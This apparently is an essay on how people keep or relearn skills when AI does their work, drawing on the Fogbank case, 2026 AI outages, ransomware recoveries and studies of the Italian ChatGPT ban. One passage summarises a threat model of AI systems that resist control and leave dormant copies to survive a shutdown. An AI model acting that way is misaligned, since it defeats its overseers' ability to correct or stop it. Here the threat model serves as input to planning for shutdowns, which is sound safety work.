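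Part of their evidence comes from the wartime Manhattan Project. They recalled in The Independent that its physicists expected producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

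An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, this "Nth Country Experiment" was meant to test whether a small country could do the same. The physicists produced a design that experts thought would probably have worked. But they did not have to cast the metal or make the explosives, where a lot of the unwritten knowledge would have mattered. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of materials and institutions.

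This is fairly good news for knowledge work, because a finished contract or program needs no further manufacture, whereas a bomb design takes much more work to turn into a bomb. The three physicists were already well trained, though, so their success is little evidence of how long it would take to train such people from scratch.

### Fogbank

The makers of Fogbank, the classified material among Stetskov's examples, did try to recover a process from records. Fogbank is part of the W76, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the production facilities, keeping only a pilot plant for small test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

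*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, gives the fullest account of what followed. NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA recognised the danger at the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a backup material that was easier to make.

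NNSA carried out none of this properly. It ran the pilot plant until 2003, spent the money on other warheads, and paid for more work there only in 2004. It shelved the backup material because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, and because the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests. The new factory was due to open in March 2005, which would have left two years to relearn the process. An unrealistic schedule and a dispute about safety rules delayed the opening by about a year.

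In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not succeed in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the backup material after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year. The standby cost included maintaining the technicians' skills, so it gives some idea of what it costs to keep a specialised workforce ready.

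The Los Alamos laboratory explained the technical fault in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the article. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but modern cleaning methods made their Fogbank purer than the original by removing too much of an impurity that the warhead needed. The old cleaning step had left some of the impurity behind, which slightly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. The original makers had never documented or controlled the impurity. Once the new team understood this, it worked out the right amount and added it deliberately.

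Collins later called this kind of thing unrecognised knowledge, meaning that people do something the way that works without realising that doing it that way matters. Keeping the old process running would have helped, because its cleaning step left the impurity in whether or not anybody knew about it. Bringing every retired worker back to Tennessee would not have helped much with the impurity, because they did not know about it either. Continued practice can therefore preserve things that neither records nor interviews would capture.

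People disagree about how much the lost expertise mattered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, said the GAO audit showed terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded from the Los Alamos article, in *Curating the Stockpile*, that NNSA only needed to give the work some emphasis. In a reply that the Center reproduced, NNSA called the difficulties normal for a new production line but acknowledged that retirements had made them worse.

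The dates support the critics more than I expected. The factory opened in about March 2006 and NNSA certified the process in 2008, so relearning it took two years or a little more, roughly what the agency had allowed. GAO noted that the factory's one-year delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The lost knowledge was a serious problem, but NNSA had planned for it. A programmer or lawyer relearning a skill would not have to wait for a factory.

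### Hidden dependencies in software and law

Software has cases similar to Fogbank. In his essay *How Microsoft Lost the API War* (2004), the programmer Joel Spolsky describes a bug in the game SimCity, which kept using memory after telling the computer it had finished with it. This did no harm on older systems, because nothing else took over the memory immediately. Windows 95 managed memory more strictly, and the game crashed. Microsoft's testers reported the crash to the Windows developers, who took the program apart, found the bug, and added code to Windows that detected SimCity and handled memory the old way.

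As with Fogbank, a cleaner process broke something that had relied on what the old process left behind. But an exact copy of SimCity contains the mistake and would still run on an old computer, whereas the written instructions for making Fogbank did not include the impurity. Hidden dependencies in software mostly cause trouble when somebody rewrites a program or moves it to a new system, and a test may reveal the problem within minutes.

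In law, problems with written records can take decades to appear. Government bonds long contained a clause promising to treat the debt *pari passu*, or on an equal footing with other debts. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott interviewed lawyers for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) and found that they kept copying the clause but couldn't agree on its purpose. In 2012, American courts held that the clause barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the investors who had refused reduced terms. Argentina defaulted in 2014.

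The lawyers had the clause's text and a rule to include it, but no longer knew why it was there. Someone who had to relearn the work from old contracts would find many such clauses and could not tell which were essential, useless or dangerous. They also could not test a clause the way a manufacturer runs a test batch, because its effect may only become clear when somebody sues.

### Rebuilding games from finished programs

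The best recent evidence for easy recovery comes from video games. A studio's programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into machine code for the players. The compiler removes all the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. Hobbyists have long tried to recreate the source code from the machine code, a process called decompilation, to run old games on new computers, modify them or preserve code that might otherwise be lost.

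Reverse engineering a video game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. In 2026 AI made it far quicker. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced on 15 October that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that recent models were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, and that AI had broken "the community aspect" of the work.

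The task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their results against the original. A "matching" decompilation aims for source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. The agent takes one small function, guesses its source code, compiles the guess with the same compiler the studio used, and compares the result with the original byte by byte. If they differ, the agent uses the mismatch to find where the guess went wrong and tries again.

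With such a check, even a poor guesser eventually finds the right answer. If each attempt independently has a chance s of matching, the average number of attempts needed is 1/s, so a 1 percent chance means about 100 attempts, which a computer can make overnight. Without the check, an answer with a 1 percent chance of being right would be worthless. Most knowledge work can't be checked this way. A lawyer drafting a new contract, for example, has no correct version to compare it with.

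A perfect match also shows only that the new source code behaves like the original. The names in the code may be guesses, and the match doesn't reveal why the studio chose one design over another.

The earlier volunteers recovered more than that, generally without documentation or help from the original programmers. They understood some games well enough to move them to new machines and change how the games worked. This meets Naur's test for a living program, so he was probably wrong that reviving a program from its text is impossible, though he was right that it is slow, at least for people.

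People can now use AI to produce the code without that understanding. According to Encounter, anyone with an AI subscription can produce a port that works at a basic level, and watching a project's percentage rise has become "a hollow numbers game". VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also quotes a complaint about "bad actors" misusing the volunteers' open-source work. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some communities have given up altogether.

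Newcomers could also learn in these communities. Read Only Memo interviewed the people who brought the console game Blue Dragon to the PC. One of them, rcold, had not programmed "a day in his life" before joining. He learned to compare the new version with the original and help fix its bugs, and an experienced developer put up with his messy early scripts. Naur similarly recommended that newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory.

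It is too early to say how many people will miss out on such a start. Nobody has measured the hobbyists' skills before and after, and Encounter still partly credits human guidance and code review for good AI-assisted work. Recovered source code is also far easier to study than machine code, so AI may leave better material for anybody who later wants to learn.

### Is the easiest work to automate also the easiest to relearn?

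An optimistic argument is that automation mostly takes away skills that people could easily recover. To automate a task, somebody has to specify it, and people can relearn the task from that written specification. Work that nobody can specify stays with humans, who keep practising it.

Older software could mostly automate only tasks whose rules people could state. Programmers could automate payroll because the rules for pay and tax were explicit. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Michael Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell to explain why computers had made less progress with tasks that people do easily but cannot describe.

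Modern AI learns from examples, so it no longer needs the specification. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, something eye doctors did not know how to do. Nobody had written a rule for it, and the finished model did not provide one. A model's weights may contain a skill of this kind in a form that no person can read. If people stop practising a similar skill, the weights are a record only for those who can run the model. They can generate as many worked examples as they like, but if the model becomes unavailable, they can study only its old outputs.

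Researchers have extracted a little of this knowledge. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not seem to use, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. But they were among the best players in the world, and an amateur might have learned nothing from the same positions.

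Chess also shows that the other half of the argument is weak, because a skill can have complete written rules and still be slow to learn. The rules of chess fit on a page, and the moves of millions of games are recorded, but becoming a grandmaster usually takes a decade or so.

I think a different property, that a computer can check the results, explains more of AI's progress in programming and games. This also helps human learners. A programming student can run their code and find out in seconds whether it works. Some of the work that AI takes over most readily is also work that people can practise without a teacher, so the optimistic argument may be partly right, though for a reason its supporters don't usually give.

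### Software, law, diagnosis and research

Organisations that decide what to automate may want a single score for codifiability. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. They calculate the risk of losing tacit knowledge as

risk = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

where κ is codifiability, IR is how irreversible the loss would be, and CM is how critical the role is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the risk reaches 0.70, the organisation keeps the human role.

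The laboratory chose the weights itself. With these weights, the risk for a fully codifiable role (κ = 1) can never exceed 0.6, however critical the role or permanent the loss, and any role with κ above 0.75 passes automatically. If a manager gave a job a high κ because its files were complete, even though nobody could learn the job from them, this safeguard would not work. Other steps in the procedure, such as a check for manual fallbacks, might still catch the mistake.

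The fields differ in what people write down and in how soon a learner finds out about a mistake. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Field | What the records usually contain | What they often lack | How a learner can check an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, tests, a history of changes | Why the team rejected other designs | Run it; bad design may take years to show |
| Law | Statutes, contracts, judgments with reasons | Confidential advice and negotiations | Compare it with decided cases |
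| Medical diagnosis | Scans, notes, guidelines, outcomes | What made the doctor suspicious | Compare it with a later biopsy or follow-up |
| Research | Papers, data, proofs | Failed attempts, laboratory technique | Check a proof, or repeat an experiment |

Of the four, software looks easiest for recovering basic skill, because people can practice at little expense and get feedback quickly. The ability to maintain a large old system is much harder to recover because, as Naur argued, documentation can't fully convey its programmers' understanding of it.

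Law has unusually good records of reasoning because judges publish the reasons for their decisions. But published judgments cover disputes that went to court, and much of a lawyer's work is keeping clients out of court. England requires new solicitors to complete two years of work experience as well as pass exams, which suggests that its regulator does not think reading is enough to learn the job.

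In diagnosis, rules are less useful than examples. A radiologist may sense that something is wrong in a scan before being able to say why, and a guideline cannot teach that. But if a hospital has kept thousands of scans with the eventual biopsy results, a trainee can still read each scan and compare the answer with the result. The trainee could use the archive to check answers, roughly as a decompilation agent uses the original machine code to check its output. This would work only if the recorded outcomes are reliable. If AI has been making the diagnoses for years, someone has to make sure that those outcomes are not just the AI's own diagnoses.

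Research is probably the kind of knowledge work in which a complete written record teaches the least about how to do the work. A mathematical proof can be correct in every line without showing how to find the next proof, and the physicists Collins studied could not build a working laser from published papers alone. Researchers also have to choose which problems are worth several years of work. They mostly learn this from supervisors and colleagues, and few publish accounts of the projects they decided against.

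## What can human skill do when AI is unavailable?

How human skill can help depends mostly on how long the AI is unavailable. For hours or days, only people who can already do the work can help. Good records are no use that quickly, because they take months to study. Over weeks or months, former practitioners have time to refresh their skills and return. Training new people begins to matter when the loss lasts for years.

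### The outage of 3 September 2026

Short failures of AI services are routine. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), some users of its Claude models had trouble for almost four hours on 16 July, mostly in the first hour. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT twice on 25 July, for less than an hour each time. When ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September, Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for several leading services to fail together.

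| Service | Trouble began (US Eastern time) | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 9:30 a.m. | About 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A routing error, fixed at about 11:17; no cause given for later errors |

The times for Claude come from Anthropic's own status updates, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic found the cause within 15 minutes but needed more than two hours to deploy a fix. OpenAI was still working on errors well after it had fixed the routing problem, according to its updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three services had problems at the same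 time for 93 minutes. That equals the time from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery, so it may overstate how long users were without all three.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The timing and the apology would be consistent with the two services sharing a data centre, but they don't prove it.

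Reports conflict on whether Google's Gemini also failed. Gulf News described complaints from several countries, starting before the other services failed, and said Google had not confirmed an outage. Notebookcheck (2026) wrote that all the Gemini models seemed unaffected. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, put Gemini's trouble between 10:45 and 11:15 a.m. Eastern time, almost exactly the period of OpenAI's routing error. Perhaps so many ChatGPT users turned to Gemini that they overloaded it, though nobody has confirmed this.

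There is little evidence of how the outage affected work. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 American complaints about ChatGPT on the tracking website Downdetector, about 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok. The complaints don't measure how much work people lost. The University of Iowa reported no direct impact on its users in a notice apparently about the same outage. Monitor remarked that life had gone on, although programmers who relied on Claude had to write their own code again.

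Most office work can wait out a three-hour AI outage. A report due on Friday can still be finished on time if the AI is down on Thursday morning, and three hours is too short to learn to write it without AI. Human skill matters in an outage this short only where delay does harm, as in checking a prescription or stopping a fraudulent payment.

Skilled employees can't fully cover for a failed AI system if there are too few of them. Suppose an AI assistant answers 900 of the 1,000 questions an insurer receives each hour, and ten excellent employees answer the other 100. When the assistant fails, the employees can still answer only 100 questions an hour. That may be acceptable if 80 of the questions are urgent and the staff can pick them out, but not if 300 are urgent.

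### Shelby's test of a fallback

A fallback is a way to keep a service going, perhaps at lower quality, when its AI fails. Companies often name human staff as the fallback. Shelby, in the study of British finance that warned about shared suppliers, argues that a manual process counts as a fallback only if it has staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise it often enough. A plan that exists only on paper "is not a control", and Shelby calls the fallback fictional if the company has closed the manual process or let it decay.

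His example is a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The firm has kept a contact centre large enough to take over, so it passes. But the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut the contact centre, and nobody would notice the missing fallback until the assistant failed. In another example, a bank replaces its fixed rules for flagging suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. Keeping the old rules up to date would give the bank a fallback that needs few skilled people.

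Shelby proposes this test as a standard for managers and has not tried it on real firms. He does not say how often is enough, and the answer must differ between answering customers and reading scans. An organisation can find out by switching the AI off for an afternoon and counting what its staff get done.

Ticong recommends a similar rehearsal for switching between AI models. A team removes its main model from a task and checks whether employees can finish the task with the backup, without asking for new access or waiting for engineers. A company that used Claude, with ChatGPT as its backup, could have passed this test on 2 September and still been stuck the next morning. To test human skill, the team has to remove the backup model too.

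### Manual work after cyberattacks

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, have forced large organisations to work without their usual computers for weeks. These are the closest well-documented cases of people suddenly having to return to manual work.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2019 and refused to pay. About a week later, it reported that the division hit hardest, which shapes aluminium into finished parts, was producing 70 to 80 percent of its normal output. That division's building systems unit had almost stopped. The smelters ran close to normal with more manual work. Joe Tidy of BBC News reported in *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) that the company switched production lines to manual operation and that long-retired workers came back to help in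 some places.

Some of the people who knew the manual procedures still worked for the company, and others had to come out of retirement. The company kept most of its output, but it estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, or roughly $35 to $40 million.

Hospitals have had to do the same. Ireland's public health service lost its computer systems to a cyberattack in May 2021, and staff went back to pen and paper. Many Irish hospitals had never given up paper charts, which made the change easier. According to PwC's review of the attack, the service had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 software applications by 21 September. The University of Vermont Medical Center relied more on electronic records than the Irish hospitals did. After attackers struck it in October 2020, the New York Times reported, its clinicians tried to reconstruct chemotherapy protocols from memory.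 They still knew how to treat cancer, but they could not look up what each patient was supposed to receive.

Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to measure the effect of ransomware attacks on American hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). Hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4. An organisation that measures only how much work its staff can do without their usual systems would miss this kind of harm.

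These attacks were harder to cope with than an AI outage in that they took down records, email and ordering systems, which an AI outage would leave running. But they were much easier in another way, because the nurses and furnace operators had been doing the core of their work the day before, and the computers had mostly stored and passed on information. A radiologist who has only approved AI diagnoses for ten years would lack that recent practice. Norsk Hydro's 70 to 80 percent is therefore probably too optimistic for work that people have handed over to AI.

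### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The best evidence on losing AI itself comes from Italy, where OpenAI disabled ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the authorities objected to how it handled personal data. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study open-source developers, who write software that anyone may read and reuse.

The researchers collected 16 weeks of public activity on GitHub, a website where developers share code, from 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change in countries where ChatGPT stayed available. If Italian activity had stayed level while French and Portuguese activity grew by 7 percent, for example, the method would attribute a fall of about 6.5 percent to the ban. This works only if activity in the groups would have changed at similar rates without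 the ban, so the researchers matched developers with similar histories and checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

The Italians' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Output means the number of new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project, so it doesn't measure the code's quality. The fall came from novices, defined as the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their output dropped by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The output of more experienced developers did not change significantly.

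There is no clear sign that people adapted as the ban went on. The estimated shortfall was about 8 percent in the first week, less than 1 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth, but the weekly figures are noisy. The ban also seems to have slowed learning. Developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after. It found no significant overall effect on output and an improvement among less experienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues reply that four days are too short to capture the effect. But the largest of their own four estimates is for the first week, so the short window can't be the whole explanation. The two studies leave it uncertain whether novices were worse off without ChatGPT in the first days.

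The 6.4 percent figure probably understates the loss for developers who depended on ChatGPT, because the study covers all active developers, including any who never used it. If, hypothetically, a third of the Italian developers had been users, their average loss would have been about 19 percent. Some may also have evaded the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The researchers found similar results for the first week alone, when they expected few people to have set one up. They also checked the release dates of rival chatbots, but not that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and remained available in Italy.

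The study's age is a bigger limit. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so experienced developers had lost little or no skill. They mostly used it to answer questions or write short pieces of code, whereas developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. The Italian results show that people who had kept their skills could manage for a month without an early chatbot, but not how much a four-week ban would disrupt work today.

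### Why developers' refusals hide the effect of AI

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a more direct comparison. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With tools from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). On that evidence, losing access to AI would not have slowed these developers down.

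That result is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 57 developers and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. It still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

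The data are unreliable mainly because many developers didn't want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, since they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

This biases the estimate downwards, because people hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two. The true average saving is 45 percent. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the measured saving is 10 percent.

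The refusals show how much developers now dislike working without AI, but not that they can't do it. They had a median of ten years' experience. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which most Uber riders can still do. Another avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without it. In an outage, that developer could still do such tasks, but at a tenth of the speed, so an employer would need ten times as many equally skilled people to maintain output. Where AI has made people much faster, their retained skill can therefore replace only a small part of the output.

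People who avoid working by hand also stop practising. The refusals to work without AI may be an early sign that some skills are fading, though METR did not test for this.

### When former practitioners can return

If an outage lasts for months, an employer can look for people who used to do the work. The best candidates may be employees in another department, where they now supervise the AI or do something unrelated. They know the organisation and may need only a few weeks to regain their skill.

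Former staff are easier to bring back if they have practised recently. In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's General Medical Council gave temporary registration to more than 11,000 doctors who had left its register or given up their licences in the previous three years. It could do this within days because they were already qualified. But registration alone was not enough for them to start work. Some retired doctors who later volunteered to give vaccinations had to submit up to 21 documents, including proof of training in preventing radicalisation. An organisation that counts on former staff could check their licences and give them access to its systems before an emergency, much as it would prepare a backup AI model.

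The number of people who can return depends on how long AI has been doing the work. Suppose a profession with 10,000 practitioners stops practising and hires no beginners. If 10 percent of those remaining retire for good, die or lose too much skill to return each year (an illustrative rate), about 5,900 could return after five years, 3,500 after ten and 1,200 after twenty. The same plan to recall former staff may work well soon after automation and fail later.

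### War and other losses that last for years

If AI is unavailable for years, beginners can finish training in time to be useful, but the remaining practitioners must teach them while still doing their own work. If 100 practitioners spend a fifth of their time teaching, they at first do only as much work as 80 would, when there are already too few of them. Teaching is worthwhile only if the outage lasts long enough for the students to make up for the lost work, and people may not know at the start whether it will.

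Few causes would make AI unavailable for that long. The shutdown of June 2026 lasted 19 days, and other models remained available throughout. War is one of the more plausible causes, because it can destroy data centres and power supplies and also prevent their repair. Even physical damage in one place could interrupt a service. *Claude AI suffers major outage amid popularity surge* (Improve the News, 2026) includes one view that blames a 2026 Claude outage on objects that struck an Amazon data centre in the Middle East, started a fire and forced a complete power shutdown, although Improve the News is a weak source for the link to Claude.

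A country that lost most of its data centres in a war would probably still have some working computers and small models that people had downloaded. It could reserve these for the most valuable work and spread its skilled people across the rest. But armies would want the same people, such as electrical engineers who can plan power grid repairs without AI, and training replacements takes years. War is therefore a stronger reason than an ordinary outage to keep some people in practice, especially in work that keeps others alive, such as running water systems and treating the injured.

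### Withdrawing AI on purpose

People might also switch off an AI system because they found it dangerous. They would then have to choose to go without it, and might have to keep making that choice for months even though the system could still do the work.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes how a government might respond to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene, he recommends circuit breakers that stop the systems automatically and allow a quick restart, similar to stock exchanges' rules for halting trading. If an AI system actively resists control, he proposes increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular computers to shutting down networks, data centres or even power supplies.

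Circuit breakers might stop AI for only minutes or hours, so only staff who had kept up their skills could take over. The more severe measures could last much longer, because Gruetzemacher wants the danger eliminated before anyone relaxes them. A hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices, and turning everything back on would let it start again. Hospitals therefore could not know in advance when their AI would return.

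He argues that leaders are likelier to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. His priorities are food, medicines and backup power, but the same reasoning applies to skill. Let H be the expected harm from leaving the AI on, V the value of the work it does each day, f the share of that value people could keep up without it, and D the number of days it stays off. Ignoring the other costs of a shutdown, withdrawal does less harm than leaving the AI on when

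H > (1 − f) × V × D

Suppose an AI system does work worth $10 million a day and engineers need 60 days to repair it. Withdrawing it for repairs costs $480 million if people can maintain 20 percent of that value without it, but only $180 million if they can maintain 70 percent. Leaders who expect $300 million in harm from leaving it running should withdraw it in the second case but not in the first, even though the system is equally dangerous in both.

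Leaders would also have to act on incomplete evidence. If there is a 10 percent chance that the system will cause $3 billion of damage, H is $300 million, but nine times out of ten the shutdown will prove unnecessary. A precaution that cost $180 million is easier to defend than one that cost $480 million. Skilled people are therefore valuable even if nobody ever finds a dangerous system, because they make it cheaper to investigate a suspicion. Cheaper shutdowns would probably lead to more false alarms, but each would do less damage.

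If only one new model is faulty, going back to an older one can also make withdrawal practical, and users lose far less than if they had to work by hand. This doesn't work if all the leading models share the fault, or if investigators don't yet know which ones have it. Competition can also discourage withdrawal. A company that withdraws its AI may lose customers to rivals that keep theirs running, and a government may worry about losing ground to other countries. Practised staff reduce that disadvantage, but they can't remove it when the rivals' AI works ten times faster than they do.

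Dependence on AI can make it impractical to switch off, even if no AI system is hostile. Gruetzemacher counts it as an accidental loss of control if people rely on AI so long that they lose essential skills or cannot collectively decide to switch it off. Managers could reach that point one department at a time, with each department cutting manual staff it had never needed. They might also misjudge f, because an untested fallback plan looks the same on paper as a working one. A government that trusted such plans could shut down a dangerous system, discover within hours that its hospitals couldn't cope, and then face strong pressure to turn the system back on.

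## What can human skill do when AI gives unreliable results?

People can withdraw a faulty AI system only if somebody has noticed the fault. Faults in imported goods are often easy to notice because a buyer can check the goods without being able to make them. When a carmaker orders 10,000 foreign bolts, an inspector who doesn't know how to forge steel can still measure a few dozen, pull some apart in a testing machine to see what load they bear, and reject the batch if they fall short of the specification.

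Checking a diagnosis, a legal argument or a program may take much of the skill needed to produce one. If an AI system's diagnosis for a tired patient is an underactive thyroid, a doctor checks it by asking what else could cause the tiredness and which findings would rule out a thyroid problem. The doctor would ask much the same questions when diagnosing the patient without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, suggests that the difficulty of checking AI's output explains why some tools help doctors more than others. In randomised trials, tools that mark suspicious spots during an examination have helped doctors find more cancers and precancerous growths, and a doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot. But in a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on written cases, against 74 percent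 for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have had no easy way to tell when to believe it, though the trial did not test this.

### Exceptions on both sides

Some goods have defects that the usual tests miss. In early 2008, American dialysis patients had severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from Chinese raw material. Somebody had adulterated it with a cheaper substance similar enough to pass the standard tests. Hospital staff noticed the cluster, and chemists used more sensitive methods to identify the contaminant within a few months. Regulators could then test every shipment for it.

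Some AI output is easy to check. Somebody who could never find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can check the factors an AI system proposes by having a computer multiply them. Proof checkers such as Lean check each step of a formal mathematical proof, so a mathematician can rely on a proof that no person has read. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician wanted to prove. Software tests have a similar limit. A payroll program could pass 200 tests and still overpay everyone who changes jobs mid-month if nobody thought to test that case.

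Checking answers seems to get harder as problems get harder. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave about two dozen students and staff at a German institute four mathematical problems and let them use ChatGPT. Correct answers fell from 95 percent on a simple percentage problem to 48 percent on an optimisation problem. On the optimisation problem, the share of ChatGPT users who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers. Fewer users thought they could prove their answer than believed it was right. This was a small pilot with no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

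### A lending model that never goes down

Silent degradation means that an AI system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a lending model whose applicants gradually change as the lender moves into a new market. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

1. The model has learned from the records of salaried employees. It approves applicants whose risk of default it puts at 4 percent, and about 4 percent of them do default. The lender breaks even at 6 percent.
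2. The lender starts advertising to freelancers. The model treats a good month as a regular income, so it assigns a 4 percent risk to freelancers whose real risk is 10 percent.
3. Freelancers grow to 40 percent of approved borrowers. The real default rate is now 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 percent, and the average loan loses money.
4. The model still scores every application within a second. Uptime, response times and error logs are all normal, so the monitoring system reports a healthy service.
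5. Borrowers take months to default. By the time the losses appear in the accounts, the lender has made many more bad loans.

Shelby recommends monitoring the mix of applicants, comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and deciding in advance how large a gap counts as a failure of the service. Monitoring the applicants could reveal the problem at the second step, long before anyone defaults. But somebody has to know that freelancers' incomes need different treatment, or the new mix will look like the result of a successful advertising campaign. A loan officer who still assesses applications by hand might notice the problem after reading fifty of them.

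Actual defaults also reveal only one kind of mistake, approving people who don't repay. If the model wrongly rejects people, the lender never finds out that they would have repaid.

A medical example suggests how long a bad model can go unnoticed. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. It may have been this poor from the start, so it isn't a clear case of degradation. But doctors and nurses see one alert at a time, so even excellent ones can't judge how a model performs across thousands of patients. Finding the fault took people who could establish which patients really had sepsis and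 someone to do the statistics.

### How often leading models guess

AI models also make up facts, even when nothing about their users has changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

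The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, 180 incorrectly and 20 partly correctly, and declines to answer the other 100. Its hallucination rate is 180/300, or 60 percent, although it answered only 18 percent of all the questions incorrectly. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

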